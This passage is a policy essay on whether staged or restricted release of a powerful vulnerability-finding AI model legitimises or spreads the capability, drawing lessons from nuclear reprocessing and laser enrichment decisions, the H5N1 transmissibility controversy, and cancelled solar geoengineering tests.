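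Small steps get less scrutiny even over shorter periods. Volokh argues that voters reasonably save their attention for large changes and defer to politicians, the media and reputable organisations on small ones. Journalists prefer new stories to further instalments of old ones. Someone who objects to every minor extension also risks looking like an extremist, which many voters and legislators want to avoid. A determined group can therefore get a series of changes adopted one at a time that the public would have rejected as a single proposal.

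A staged release seems well suited to this mechanism, because the pauses between stages also give the public time to get used to the capability. The mechanism works only when each step is small enough to seem unimportant and the public has no strong feelings. Where opponents are already alert, a series of steps can be harder to get through than one large step. Volokh compares raising a tax from 20 to 40 per cent in one political fight with raising it by two points ten times, which would give opponents ten fights. One could look for the effect of familiarity by comparing the coverage and criticism each stage gets with the risk it adds. If later stages add as much risk as the first but attract far less attention, people have probably grown used to the capability without learning that it is safe.

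### Proof that it can be done

A demonstration can spread a capability even if nobody comes to approve of it. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk of harm from spreading true information. He distinguishes specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, from a general idea, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb. A developer with the right skills may need only the idea. Bostrom adds that merely demonstrating that something is possible can make it more likely that somebody else will replicate it.

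A restricted release keeps the model's weights from rivals, but it still shows them that a model can do the task and that work in that direction is likely to succeed. Drawing attention to an idea can make it more dangerous even if it is already public, because attackers would otherwise have many possible methods to search through. Secrecy also carries some risk, since an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may conclude that it is valuable.

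Bostrom also describes how the leader in an arms race can undermine its own position. Suppose a country can keep only about one generation of weapons secret from its enemy. If it develops new generations faster, its lead doesn't grow, but both countries get more destructive weapons sooner. AI developers might face the same problem if their rivals learn quickly from each announcement.

A demonstration's effect on rivals depends on what they already believed. OpenAI, whose GPT-5.5 was only weeks behind Mythos Preview, probably learned little from it about what was possible. A less advanced company, or a government that had doubted the technology, may have learned more. The best evidence of such an effect would be projects that began or changed direction after the demonstration, whose founders cited it as a reason, and whose results appeared only after enough time to build something.

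When a developer gives a demonstration to encourage restraint, the more convincingly it proves the danger to officials, the more it persuades rivals that the work is worth doing. If rivals then succeed, the developer can argue that its own restrictions no longer protect anyone, which would be a reason for general release even if the capability were as dangerous as before.

### Ignorance and justified learning

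People who refuse every pilot for fear of what might follow will have less evidence for later decisions. Callies argues that more research may be the only way to find out whether the effects of aerosol injection are a reason not to use it. Similarly, a developer that never lets outsiders use a model will know less about whether its safeguards work, and a rival may release an equivalent anyway. Volokh describes another problem, the "slippery slope inefficiency", in which a measure that most people think beneficial fails because some of them fear what it will lead to. In cybersecurity, that could leave flaws unrepaired.

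McKinnon discusses a stronger form of the argument, in which a future government facing a climate emergency might use an untested technology if nobody has developed a safe one. She replies that a well-tested technology could be more dangerous in the hands of a ruthless regime, because it would be more likely to work. The same applies to a hacking model, since a pilot that makes the model more reliable also makes a stolen copy more useful. Her reply does not show that ignorance is safer, and she does not call for a moratorium on research. She wants someone to watch research programmes for lock-in and have the power to slow them or shut them down.

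Some later acceptance is also reasonable. Volokh gives the example of a small school-choice programme. If it fails, voters become more sceptical of a larger one. If it succeeds, people who doubted only the government's competence have a good reason to support expansion, while people who object to school choice in principle have helped their opponents. Volokh accepts that someone might welcome such a slippery slope if they doubt their own opposition to the later step and expect that whatever persuades other people will persuade them too.

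The cost example suggests a way to tell learning from legitimisation. If the pilot shows that the capability is worth 110, the evidence justifies general release, which would be worthwhile even at the original cost of 100. If the capability is still worth only 80, the developer is releasing it because it has already spent 40. However, real pilots do not produce a single figure for a capability's value, and a developer that has paid for one has a motive to interpret ambiguous results as justifying release.

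## What do nuclear demonstrations and deferrals show?

Governments have demonstrated and deferred nuclear capabilities since 1945, so one can compare what the people involved expected with what other countries later did. The most detailed evidence comes from President Jimmy Carter's 1977 decision to put off commercial plutonium separation, and from a laser method of enriching uranium that American regulators have licensed twice.

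### Two rejected proposals and India's "peaceful" explosion

In June 1945, five weeks before the first atomic bomb test, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, wrote a report for the US Secretary of War. They proposed showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island before using it on Japan. Their main concern was the years after the war. They expected a surprise attack to destroy other countries' trust and start an arms race, but thought a government that had shown the bomb without using it could credibly offer to give it up if others did too.

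The Franck group also saw how a demonstration could backfire. They argued that if international control proved unattainable, the United States would do better to put off showing the bomb, because other countries would then have to join the race without knowing that such a weapon worked.

Four physicists who advised the government on the bomb's use, including Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, reported a few days later that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. Officials had already objected that the bomb might fail in front of its audience, that the Japanese might move prisoners of war to the site, and that the Americans had very few bombs to spare. These were reasons to doubt that a demonstration would make Japan surrender, but the Franck group had wanted it chiefly to persuade the countries that might build bombs later. Nobody found out whether it would have persuaded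 them. The Soviet Union already had spies inside the Manhattan Project, so Stalin would have known about the bomb before any demonstration in the desert.

In 1952 Vannevar Bush, who had run American military research during the Second World War, was serving on a State Department panel on disarmament. He urged the Secretary of State to postpone the first test of a thermonuclear device, planned for 1 November, a few days before a presidential election. Bush thought the next president should make the decision. He also wanted the United States to seek an agreement with the Soviet Union, before testing, that neither country would test such a device. The agreement would have needed no inspectors, because neither side could develop the weapon without testing it, and neither could hide an explosion of that size.

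Senior officials rejected the postponement, and the test went ahead on schedule. The Soviet Union tested a bomb containing thermonuclear fuel nine months later and a full two-stage hydrogen bomb in 1955. Soviet work on such weapons began in the 1940s, before the American test, so an American delay alone would probably not have stopped it. The likely effect of Bush's proposed joint ban is harder to judge because nobody presented it to the Soviet Union. In 1954 he still called the decision to go ahead with the test a grave error.

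India carried out a demonstration on 18 May 1974, when it set off a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert and called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. The description was less odd then than it sounds now, because both superpowers had programmes for digging and mining with nuclear explosions, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which India had not signed, promised its members the benefits of such explosions. But India had made the plutonium in a research reactor that Canada supplied for peaceful purposes, and Canada soon ended nuclear cooperation with India.

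In 1975 the main nuclear exporting countries began to meet in London. According to Resources for the Future, an American research institute, they tightened their list of controlled items, which included reprocessing plants, and agreed uniform safeguards for nuclear exports. India's test thus led to restraint by suppliers, which India had not wanted. The test did not win acceptance for "peaceful" explosions, but in 2008, ten years after India had openly tested weapons, the suppliers exempted it from their main condition for nuclear trade.

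### Carter's deferral of reprocessing

India's test also changed how American politicians saw reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from used reactor fuel. The plutonium can be used in reactors or bombs. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Fuel Reprocessing* (2008), people in the early nuclear industry thought reprocessing was essential because uranium seemed scarce. They also hoped to build breeder reactors, which produce more fuel than they consume by turning ordinary uranium into plutonium.

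The American industry was struggling before any president tried to restrain it. A plant at West Valley, New York, closed for upgrades in 1972 and never reopened because it could not meet stricter regulations. General Electric gave up on a plant in Illinois the same year. That left Barnwell, a large commercial plant under construction in South Carolina since 1970.

On 28 October 1976, days before the election, President Gerald Ford announced that reprocessing should go ahead only if there was sound reason to think the world could overcome the risk of nuclear proliferation. Frontline's *Presidential Actions*, a short history critical of Carter's later policy, presents this as a compromise that would have let Ford open the Barnwell plant if he had won. Ford's proposed deferral of up to three years would also have added little delay, because environmental hearings could easily have taken two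 years and the government had not yet designed its part of the plant, which would prepare the waste for disposal.

Carter went further on 7 April 1977. In his *Nuclear Power Policy Statement on Decisions Reached Following a Review* (1977), he deferred commercial reprocessing indefinitely and refused federal encouragement or money for the Barnwell plant. He also put off the commercial use of breeder reactors, kept an embargo on exports of reprocessing and enrichment technology, and proposed an international study of fuel cycles that would give countries less direct access to plutonium. The United States would expand its production of enriched uranium so that it could offer guaranteed supplies to countries that went without reprocessing.

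Carter meant this as an example to other countries, according to Frontline. His advisers reasoned that nobody needed reprocessing for the foreseeable future, either for economic reasons or to save uranium, so the added risk of proliferation wasn't worth taking. If the country with the most nuclear experience gave up the technology for these reasons, others might conclude they could do without it too.

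The deferral was a weak signal, though, because the United States gave up little by making it. Carter said that American experience showed a nuclear power programme could be viable and economic without reprocessing, and he acknowledged that the United States had a great deal of coal. Resources for the Future reported that countries without much fuel of their own thought only the United States, with its uranium and fossil fuels, could put the danger of proliferation ahead of energy supply. European competitors suspected the Americans of trying to protect their dominance in conventional reactors. American pressure on other countries' contracts had aroused these suspicions before the April announcement, and an offer to sell more American fuel was unlikely to remove them.

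France, Britain and Japan continued with their plans for commercial reprocessing. Carter's economic argument didn't address their main concern, which was whether they could rely on foreign fuel. The Arab oil embargo of 1973 was recent, and as Resources for the Future pointed out, no president could absolutely guarantee supply when Congress also had a say. Even a country that accepted every figure in the American argument might have paid extra for its own plutonium.

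### The exception at Tokai

Japan had just finished a prototype reprocessing plant at Tokai, which cost more than $200 million. The plant was to run on fuel from the United States, and under an agreement between the two countries, Japan could reprocess that fuel only if the Americans concurred that safeguards could be applied effectively. Carter therefore had to decide almost at once whether his example allowed exceptions.

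Charles Costello's 2003 article in Asia Pacific: Perspectives, which draws on declassified American documents, describes how serious the dispute became. Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda called it a "life or death" issue for Japan. His envoy argued that Japan had joined the NPT partly for the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology, and that it had built Tokai with American guidance and encouragement. Japanese officials also objected that France and West Germany already had similar plants. The American ambassador warned that the damage would be severe and long-lasting, and Carter promised to speed up a compromise himself.

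*Options Paper to the President on the Japanese Nuclear Reprocessing Facility* (Smith, Holbrooke and Nye, 1977) sets out three ways to let the plant run. Two involve coprocessing, which leaves the plutonium mixed with uranium instead of producing it pure.

| Option | Added cost, with debt and interest | Main drawback, according to the officials |
|---|---|---|
| Run the plant as designed on a limited amount of fuel, to test better safeguards | About $15 million | Brazil, Pakistan or India might demand the same treatment |
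| Run it as designed on about 70 tons of fuel, then experiment with coprocessing | Up to $241–380 million | It still allows the separation of some pure plutonium |
| Run it only after converting it to coprocessing | Up to $243–400 million | Japan would probably refuse, and would call the demand discriminatory |

The three State Department officials worried about precedent, much as critics of AI pilots do. They wrote that any trial should rest on the explicit premise that its results would not "legitimize" reprocessing, and they gave reasons for treating Tokai as a special case. Tokai was a finished pilot plant in a country that had joined the NPT. Barnwell had more than six times its capacity, and the United States, unlike Japan, already had experience of reprocessing. The officials wanted Tokai to run experimentally for a fixed period and then be evaluated again, because this would help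 them argue that it set no precedent.

They recommended the middle option. They also wanted Japan to say publicly that using plutonium in ordinary reactors was premature, to put off major steps towards a much larger plant, to separate no more plutonium than its research needed, and to accept continuous international inspection.

Other officials doubted that coprocessing would achieve much. Costello quotes a Nuclear Regulatory Commission memo warning that a country with a suitable facility might extract the plutonium from the mixture within days. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, thought none of the technical options was very good. He told Carter that Tokai was bound to look like an exception and that limiting the damage would depend on the political conditions that came with it.

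The September compromise relied largely on such conditions. Japan could run the plant as designed for two years, using American fuel, and would postpone its decision on coprocessing until the research and the international study had progressed. According to a memo Brzezinski sent Carter shortly before the deal, Japan accepted that it would get no American-origin fuel for the plant after those two years unless it adopted coprocessing. Japan also postponed a plant for converting plutonium, which it needed to use Tokai's output as reactor fuel.

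The compromise had what would be called exit conditions in an AI pilot: an end date, a limited supply of fuel, and the Americans' ability to stop the programme by withholding consent. But these conditions depended on continued American support for the policy behind them. Frontline reports that in 1982 the Reagan administration began to let Japan and the European Community reprocess American-origin fuel under approvals that covered whole programmes instead of single cases.

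It is hard to say how much the exception encouraged other countries. Pakistan had already signed a contract with France for a reprocessing plant, and Brazil had one with West Germany, so both would have wanted their plants whatever the Americans decided about Tokai. The compromise did weaken the American case against those plants.

### Did the example fail?

Carter's example failed to get the other leading nuclear countries to give up commercial reprocessing. Congress tried to turn the policy into law with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which sought a right of American consent before other countries reprocessed American material, but the law bound some countries more than others. The European Community's existing agreement contained no such right, and in 1980 Carter signed an order that let cooperation with the Community continue anyway. His successors renewed the exemption until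 1995, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Some decisions did match what the United States wanted. Resources for the Future credited American pressure with ending a French contract to build reprocessing facilities in South Korea, where Washington had great influence. France and West Germany pledged to export no more reprocessing or enrichment plants, but kept their existing deals with Pakistan and Brazil. France dropped the Pakistani contract in 1978, after the Resources for the Future assessment. Frontline, though critical of Carter, accepts that American pressure affected some governments' decisions and encouraged opposition parties and campaigners in countries where nuclear power was controversial.

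Most of this evidence concerns pressure, some of which came before the deferral, but the American example may still have made that pressure easier to apply. In the options paper, Smith and colleagues predicted that Japan would reject compulsory coprocessing as discriminatory, partly because the United States had never done it. They also feared that permission for Tokai would lead American industry to demand the same for Barnwell. Both passages suggest that officials thought their own country's conduct limited what they could ask of others. A government that was paying to finish Barnwell would have found it harder to ask Japan to postpone a larger plant.

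A developer that withholds a model might expect a similar result. Its example would do little to stop a rival that had already invested heavily and had its own reasons to continue. It could have more influence on a company that depended on the developer, or on a government deciding what to ask of all developers.

In the United States, commercial reprocessing remained on hold after President Ronald Reagan lifted the ban in October 1981. That month Allied, the company behind Barnwell, halted the project after concluding that private firms could not carry it through and that reprocessing was commercially impracticable. In 1993 President Bill Clinton announced that the United States would not encourage the civil use of plutonium but would keep its existing commitments to Western Europe and Japan.

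Frontline blames Carter's policy for the loss of industrial momentum. Four years of official discouragement can't have helped a company with an idle plant, and investors had reason to fear that a later president would ban reprocessing again. But two other American plants had failed before the deferral, so poor economics probably explains more of the loss. Few companies still wanted to reprocess fuel by the time the government allowed it again. If Carter's decision contributed to this, the deferral helped lock in restraint, much as critics fear that pilot projects lock in a technology.

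### SILEX, from test loop to licensed plant

The second detailed case began as a small demonstration and has come close to commercial use. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain fission in a reactor. Most reactors need about 3 to 5 per cent, and weapons usually need far more. Commercial enrichment plants today use gas centrifuges.

SILEX (Separation of Isotopes by Laser Excitation) is a way of enriching uranium invented in Australia in the 1990s. *SILEX*, an article from the Washington research centre CSIS, explains that a finely tuned infrared laser acts slightly more on uranium-235 than on the heavier uranium-238 as uranium hexafluoride gas flows past. Equipment further along can then draw off gas slightly richer in uranium-235, and operators repeat the process until the gas is rich enough.

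Global Laser Enrichment (GLE), a venture then led by General Electric and Hitachi, asked to test its laser enrichment process at a fuel plant in Wilmington, North Carolina. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved this "test loop" on 12 May 2008, according to its *Global Laser Enrichment Facility Licensing*. GLE applied for a full commercial plant 13 months later, before it had publicly shown that the process would be profitable.

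In a September 2009 letter published by Common Dreams (2009), critics warned the commission that licensing a commercial plant might have a "demonstration effect" on other countries. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group, gave the example of Iran, which had worked on laser enrichment in secret since the 1970s. The centre thought that American success would probably encourage Iran to continue. This is the proof-of-feasibility mechanism, since the critics expected other countries to learn from the plant's existence even if its design stayed secret.

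In November 2010 the American Physical Society, a professional body for physicists, made a more modest request, petitioning the commission to require every applicant for an enrichment or reprocessing licence to assess the proliferation risks of its plant. More than 2,300 people and organisations commented, mostly in identical emails supporting the petition.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed the Wilmington plant on 25 September 2012 and denied the petition the following June. In *Nuclear Proliferation Assessment in Licensing Process for Enrichment or Reprocessing Facilities* (2013), the commission argued that a company lacks the intelligence information needed for a useful assessment, and that the commission's rules already protected secrets and nuclear material. The petition had also claimed that commercial success might attract countries that wanted weapons. The commission replied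 that it does not consider whether a licence might show a technology to be feasible or commercially viable, and that any wider foreign interest was mainly a matter for the President and Congress.

James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, had already complained that nobody had made a comprehensive proliferation assessment at any stage. Scientific American's *U.S. Grants License for Laser-Powered Uranium Enrichment* quotes him calling the licence "a tremendous failure of process". The commission answered that the State Department had assessed SILEX in 1999, when Australia transferred the technology to the United States. GLE had also done an assessment for its own purposes, but the commission did not consider it.

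Acton and the commission were partly addressing different questions. An assessment like the one made in 1999 examines whether safeguards and other controls will protect a transferred technology, and whether the recipient will keep to peaceful uses. The critics wanted to know whether a working American plant would persuade other governments to develop the technology themselves. Even perfect protection of GLE's secrets would not settle that question, and the commission's licensing process did not require anyone to answer it.

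They also disagreed about detection. The commission pointed out that the Wilmington site would be hard to hide because it would cover nearly 100 acres and have a main building of about 600,000 square feet. But a country seeking one bomb doesn't need a commercial plant. *The Double-Edged Sword of Laser Enrichment*, published by NTI, a group that works to reduce nuclear threats, cites a 2016 estimate that a laser plant smaller than a basketball court could make about 30 kilograms of 90 per cent enriched uranium a year, enough for at least one weapon. NTI adds that such a plant would still need rare expertise and powerful lasers that many countries would struggle to obtain.

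Market conditions eventually stopped the Wilmington plant. In 2016 General Electric and Hitachi announced that they wanted to leave GLE, citing changed business priorities and a difficult market. Laser Focus World's *SILEX laser uranium enrichment technology may create new nuclear-proliferation risks* (2016) reports that Ryan Snyder, who published a study of the technology's proliferation risks that year, called this a second chance to think about them. He expected laser enrichment to spread, as earlier methods had, if someone demonstrated it commercially.

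The pause did not lead to new limits. In the same year, the US Department of Energy agreed to sell GLE a large stock of depleted uranium left over from earlier enrichment. This gave the company a reason to plan another plant at Paducah, Kentucky. The original licence ended in January 2021, and the following month Silex Systems and the Canadian uranium company Cameco completed their takeover of GLE. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Global Laser Enrichment (GLE)*, the test loop meanwhile grew from laboratory-bench scale to an industrial-sized separator. GLE announced in September 2025 that it had completed a large-scale demonstration.

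The commission licensed the Kentucky plant on 30 November 2026, after a 16-month review that finished two months early. WKMS's *Global Laser Enrichment granted license for first-of-its-kind uranium facility in Paducah* (2026) puts the cost at $1.76 billion and reports that workers have begun clearing the site and production is due to start by 2030. The licence allows up to 6 million units of enrichment work a year, compared with NTI's figure of 4.8 million for current American output. The plant may still not be built. World Nuclear News' *NRC issues licence for world's first commercial laser enrichment plant* (2026) notes that GLE has not made its final investment decision, and the company never built the plant it received a licence for in 2012.

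This partly supports the critics, because the demonstration clearly helped to make commercial use possible. The test loop kept the technology going through a change of owners and a long slump, and the new plant will rely on what GLE learned there. Yet 18 years passed between the first approved test and the Kentucky licence, and low uranium prices held SILEX back for much of that time. It revived after the market and politics changed. NTI reports that the United States imports more than 70 per cent of its enriched uranium, and the Trump administration wants more nuclear power, partly for data centres.

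GLE learned a good deal about whether the process works at scale, but its tests could not show whether other countries would copy it. After the 2025 demonstration, CSIS was still calling for a comprehensive public assessment of the proliferation risks. The National Interest's *Is America About to Launch a New Wave of Nuclear Proliferation?* reports that the official list of American sites open to international inspectors left out GLE's laser testing areas. Inspectors therefore missed a chance to learn how to monitor the process while GLE was testing it.

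The regulator's language has changed too. In 2013 the commission insisted that it neither encouraged nor discouraged any technology. In 2026 its chairman described the quick approval of the licence as a sign of the commission's commitment to "enabling the safe and secure deployment of innovative fuel cycle technologies". This looks like growing acceptance of the technology without new evidence about the danger, but the government's wish for more domestic fuel explains the change at least as well as the test loop does.

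The critics' main prediction, that other countries would follow, is still untested because it depended on commercial success and no commercial plant has opened. Even a new laser programme in Iran would be weak evidence for it, because Iran's interest predates the Wilmington tests by decades. American policy on conventional enrichment may matter more to such governments. Mintz and Sharp (2026) point out in *Balancing global uranium enrichment needs and proliferation risks* that the Trump administration has demanded that Iran give up enrichment entirely while apparently tolerating its spread elsewhere.

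### Limits of the comparison with AI

The United States could set terms for the Tokai plant because it had a right to control the fuel the plant needed. About 70 tons of fuel yields a limited amount of plutonium, after which the operator has to ask for more fuel. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers has similar control, since it can cap each customer's use and refuse to renew access. It loses that control once somebody steals or publishes the weights, because anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model as often as they like and make more copies at almost no cost.

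Restraint also depends on the number of suppliers. Seven governments began the London talks in 1975 and were able to agree on a list of equipment to control. Carter's officials still failed to stop several sales, because the United States no longer dominated the market. An equivalent agreement on AI would have to cover every company able to train a comparable model, because any company that published its model's weights would supply the capability to everyone else.

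Inspection would also be harder for AI. Bush could propose a test ban without inspectors because a thermonuclear explosion is detectable from another continent. Reprocessing and centrifuge plants are less conspicuous, but they are large, fixed and full of specialised equipment. NTI and CSIS both warn that laser enrichment would give inspectors less to look for, because the buildings are small and the lasers have ordinary civilian uses, but a laser plant still needs a supply of uranium hexafluoride. A copied hacking model needs only computers of a kind that thousands of firms own, and nothing about the building would show what the model was doing.

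Governments also have more time to review nuclear projects than AI models. The American Physical Society filed its petition almost two years before the commission granted the first licence, and 14 years later there is still no plant. OpenAI had a model close to Mythos Preview within weeks. A review as slow as the SILEX one would finish long after several more generations of models had appeared.

The nuclear record may make deferral look more durable than it would be in AI. Barnwell stayed closed after Reagan lifted the ban because its owners saw no profit in opening it, and the Wilmington plant stalled because uranium was cheap. In neither case did a company spend decades withholding something that customers were eager to buy.

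Deferral also has a different downside in cybersecurity. When Japan postponed its conversion plant, it gave up some energy independence but did not become easier to attack with a nuclear weapon. A software company that goes without a vulnerability-finding model may leave flaws open that an attacker with a similar model will find. A company that gets the model early can repair some of those flaws for good, whereas separating plutonium does nothing to disable anyone else's bomb.

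## What followed contested small experiments in virology and solar geoengineering?

Contested experiments in virology and solar geoengineering are a closer match for an AI pilot than a laser enrichment plant is, because a plant takes years to license and build, and a small team can run an experiment much faster. The public heard about the most disputed virology experiments only after the scientists had finished them, whereas most of the argument over solar geoengineering has been about tests that had not yet happened, several of which opponents have stopped.

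### The bird flu papers

In late 2011 the journals *Science* and *Nature* each had a draft paper on H5N1, a bird flu virus that had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. The virus did not spread from person to person. Ron Fouchier's group in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin had each produced a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people. Kawaoka argued that such work could show how H5N1 might start spreading among mammals. Critics worried that the virus might escape from a laboratory, or that terrorists might follow the papers to make it.

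US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the government on research open to misuse, what the journals should print. Epstein (2025) explains in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the board had no legal power over the journals. It first recommended publishing the papers without the details that would most help someone misuse the research. In March 2012 it reversed this advice, unanimously for a revised version of Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full within three months.

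Michael Osterholm, a member of the board, supported the research but not the way it was published. He told CIDRAP, a news service he also publishes, that scientists had not exhausted the ways of giving the key details only to people who needed them (*Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends*, 2013). Sharing the details that way would have been equivalent to a restricted release.

### The scientists' own moratorium

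In January 2012, while the board was still deliberating, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause in work that would make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. They extended the pause, and it lasted a year. Giving up the experiments for that long was a real sacrifice, but the signatories had set the terms themselves and could end the pause whenever they agreed to.

By October 2012, three of the researchers wanted to end the pause. In *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended*, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012) cited safety reviews by experienced professionals in several countries. The reviews did not all agree. Advisers to the Dutch government were satisfied with the conditions in Fouchier's existing permit, while Canada's public health agency wanted the highest level of containment for viruses of this kind.

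When 40 scientists declared the moratorium over on 23 January 2013, they wrote that its aims had been met in some countries and nearly met in others. The United States, which had funded both original studies, was still writing its guidelines. Fouchier said the group had not waited for the Americans because nobody knew how long they would take. He expected the part of his work that had no American funding to restart within weeks, but Kawaoka had to wait for the guidelines. The scientists' promise had expired, so the remaining delay came from the funder.

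Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, told CIDRAP that ending the pause was "premature and irresponsible". He said that nobody independent had compared the risks with the benefits, and that scientists and funders with an interest in the work had dominated the official meetings about it. In an editorial, *Nature* also regretted the lack of an independent analysis, but credited the pause with better explanations of safety precautions and closer scrutiny of the claimed health benefits.

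The American rules followed in February. They required officials above the funding agency, in the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), to review proposals to make H5N1 transmissible through the air between mammals. A proposal had to meet seven criteria, including that no safer method could answer the same scientific question and that the virus could evolve naturally. Epstein considers the requirement about natural evolution the most important. Studying a virus that would probably never exist outside the laboratory offers little protection, and a laboratory accident becomes the most likely way for it to cause an outbreak.

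HHS could block the funding, but its approval did not require the agency to provide it. A report by the radio station WFDD included the assessment that both 2011 studies would have been approved, though after much more thought. If that is right, the controversy led to a review procedure that allowed the kind of research behind it to continue.

### The funding pause and the four reviews

The next interruption came after federal laboratories reported in 2014 that they had shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus and contaminated a milder flu strain with H5N1. None of these incidents involved engineered pandemic viruses, but in October the White House stopped funding work that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. Agencies could exempt only projects that were urgently necessary for public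 health or national security.

Scientists were divided by this time. One group wanted such work curtailed until someone had assessed the risks quantitatively and objectively. Another, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, called the research safe and essential and warned that its benefits were hard to predict. The government then held two symposia, paid a contractor for a risk-benefit analysis and asked the biosecurity board for recommendations. The pause thus led to the kind of study that critics had found missing in 2013. But it was always meant to end when the government adopted a new policy, so its end would not mean that the work had been found safe.

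HHS ended the pause for its own research in December 2017, when it introduced a broader review of proposals to create what it called enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. Only four proposals went through this review over the next seven years.

| Reviewed from | Decision |
|---|---|
| 2018 (two projects frozen by the pause) | HHS approved both, with changes to reduce the risks and increase the benefits |
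| 2019 | HHS funded only the parts that did not involve enhanced pathogens |
| 2024 | HHS did not approve the project |

The two approved projects were in the same laboratories that had started the controversy, according to the *Science* report quoted in University of Wisconsin–Madison's *After criticism, federal officials to revisit policy for reviewing risky virus experiments*. Officials had not announced the approvals. After critics complained, officials named the projects but did not release the risk reviews. Funding resumed in 2019 and has since ended, according to HHS.

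Epstein doubts that two approvals in seven years show restraint. The low number surprised people who had helped to write the policy, and it doesn't fit a survey of biosafety professionals in which 63 of 361 respondents said their institutions did research that might create pathogens covered by the policy. Some of the 63 may have worked at the same place or misunderstood the definition. If that doesn't explain the gap, most of the relevant research was never reviewed.

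The conditions also became looser in places, even though everybody in the field agreed that the danger was extreme. The 2013 criteria were mandatory, whereas in a 2017 document HHS told reviewers to "consider" them, though Epstein doesn't know whether the wording changed any decision. A new policy in 2024 covered more research but dropped the strictest condition, that the pathogen be a plausible source of a future pandemic.

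### A ban, fifteen years later

The 2024 policy never took effect as planned. It was due to start on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The day before, President Trump signed an order to stop federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research" (roughly, work that makes a pathogen more harmful or transmissible) and to revise or replace the policy within 120 days.

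By then, people had argued for five years about whether the COVID-19 pandemic began in a laboratory in Wuhan, where the United States had funded coronavirus research. Epstein finds no definitive evidence either way, but the suspicion alone made the subject far more important politically than the two papers about ferrets had.

Reason (2025) reported in September that the administration had missed its own deadline. The affected projects stayed suspended. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (U.S. Government, 2026) appeared in July 2026, more than ten months late. It bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible, if the result could seriously harm society. If a project merely might have such an outcome, an independent body must determine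 that the work is not banned before an agency can fund it. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for life sciences for up to five years.

In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson (2026), a long-standing critic of such research, reads the ban as covering experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. The text supports his reading, since their work made a virus more transmissible. The rest of the ban's scope is less clear. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that in practice the policy could be anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive". According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology objects that the categories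 are so broad that they will hamper the response to future outbreaks.

The suspended projects suggest that the second worry is justified. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the policy, counts 40 of them, about half on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The projects must stay on hold until the funding agencies issue their own rules and the review body exists. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from the main American funder of medical research, set deadlines for these steps in October and November 2026.

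The 2011 experiments led first to a system for licensing such work, which the same two laboratories later used. A ban came much later, and it is hard to credit to the experiments, because accidents prompted the 2014 pause and the 2025 order followed a pandemic. Wain-Hobson traces most of the list of banned outcomes to a 2004 expert report, which predates the dispute. The review scheme that the government revived in 2012 had been proposed by the biosecurity board five years earlier. The ferret studies seem to have mattered mainly because they led officials to adopt rules that advisers had already written.

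The restraint also has a large gap because it is tied to federal funding. The government says it would need new legislation to stop all dangerous work of this kind, including privately funded research. The restraint also excludes purely computational research unless certain foreign parties take part, although officials plan to monitor how biologists use AI.

### Solar tests, cancelled and funded

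Solar geoengineering includes stratospheric aerosol injection, which Callies and Andow disagreed about, and other ways of reflecting sunlight, such as brightening clouds with sea-salt spray. A small outdoor test releases far too little material to affect the climate, but opponents see it as a step towards a technology that would affect every country.

| Project | What it involved | What became of it |
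|---|---|---|
| SPICE (British universities) | Pumping water up a hose to a balloon 1 km above an airfield | The team cancelled the test in 2012 but continued its laboratory and computer work |
| SCoPEx (Harvard University) | Releasing up to about 2 kg of mineral particles in the stratosphere and measuring the effects | A preparatory flight in Sweden fell through in 2021, and Harvard ended the project in 2024 |
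| Alameda, California (University of Washington) | Spraying sea salt from the deck of a retired aircraft carrier | The test began in April 2024; the city halted it within weeks and refused to let it resume |
| ARIA (a British government research agency) | A £56.8 million programme with 21 projects, five of them with outdoor experiments | The agency announced the projects in May 2025 and required environmental assessments and local consultation before any outdoor work |
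| Stardust (a private Israeli-American company) | Developing a particle, and a way of spreading it, to sell to governments | The company raised $60 million in October 2025 |

The tests were cancelled for reasons other than physical safety. SPICE would have sprayed only water, but the team had no agreed rules to work under, and people connected with the project had applied for a patent on a similar device. Harvard's Swedish flight would have released nothing, but the Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, opposed it because of where the research might lead. In Alameda, the city council rejected the test even though the city's own consultants had found no measurable health risk.

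Low, Baum and Sovacool (2023) describe how two Silicon Valley enthusiasts launched solar geoengineering balloons in Baja California without intending to measure anything. The launches caused such an uproar that Mexico's government moved to prohibit the activity. The pair's company, Make Sunsets, carried on in the United States.

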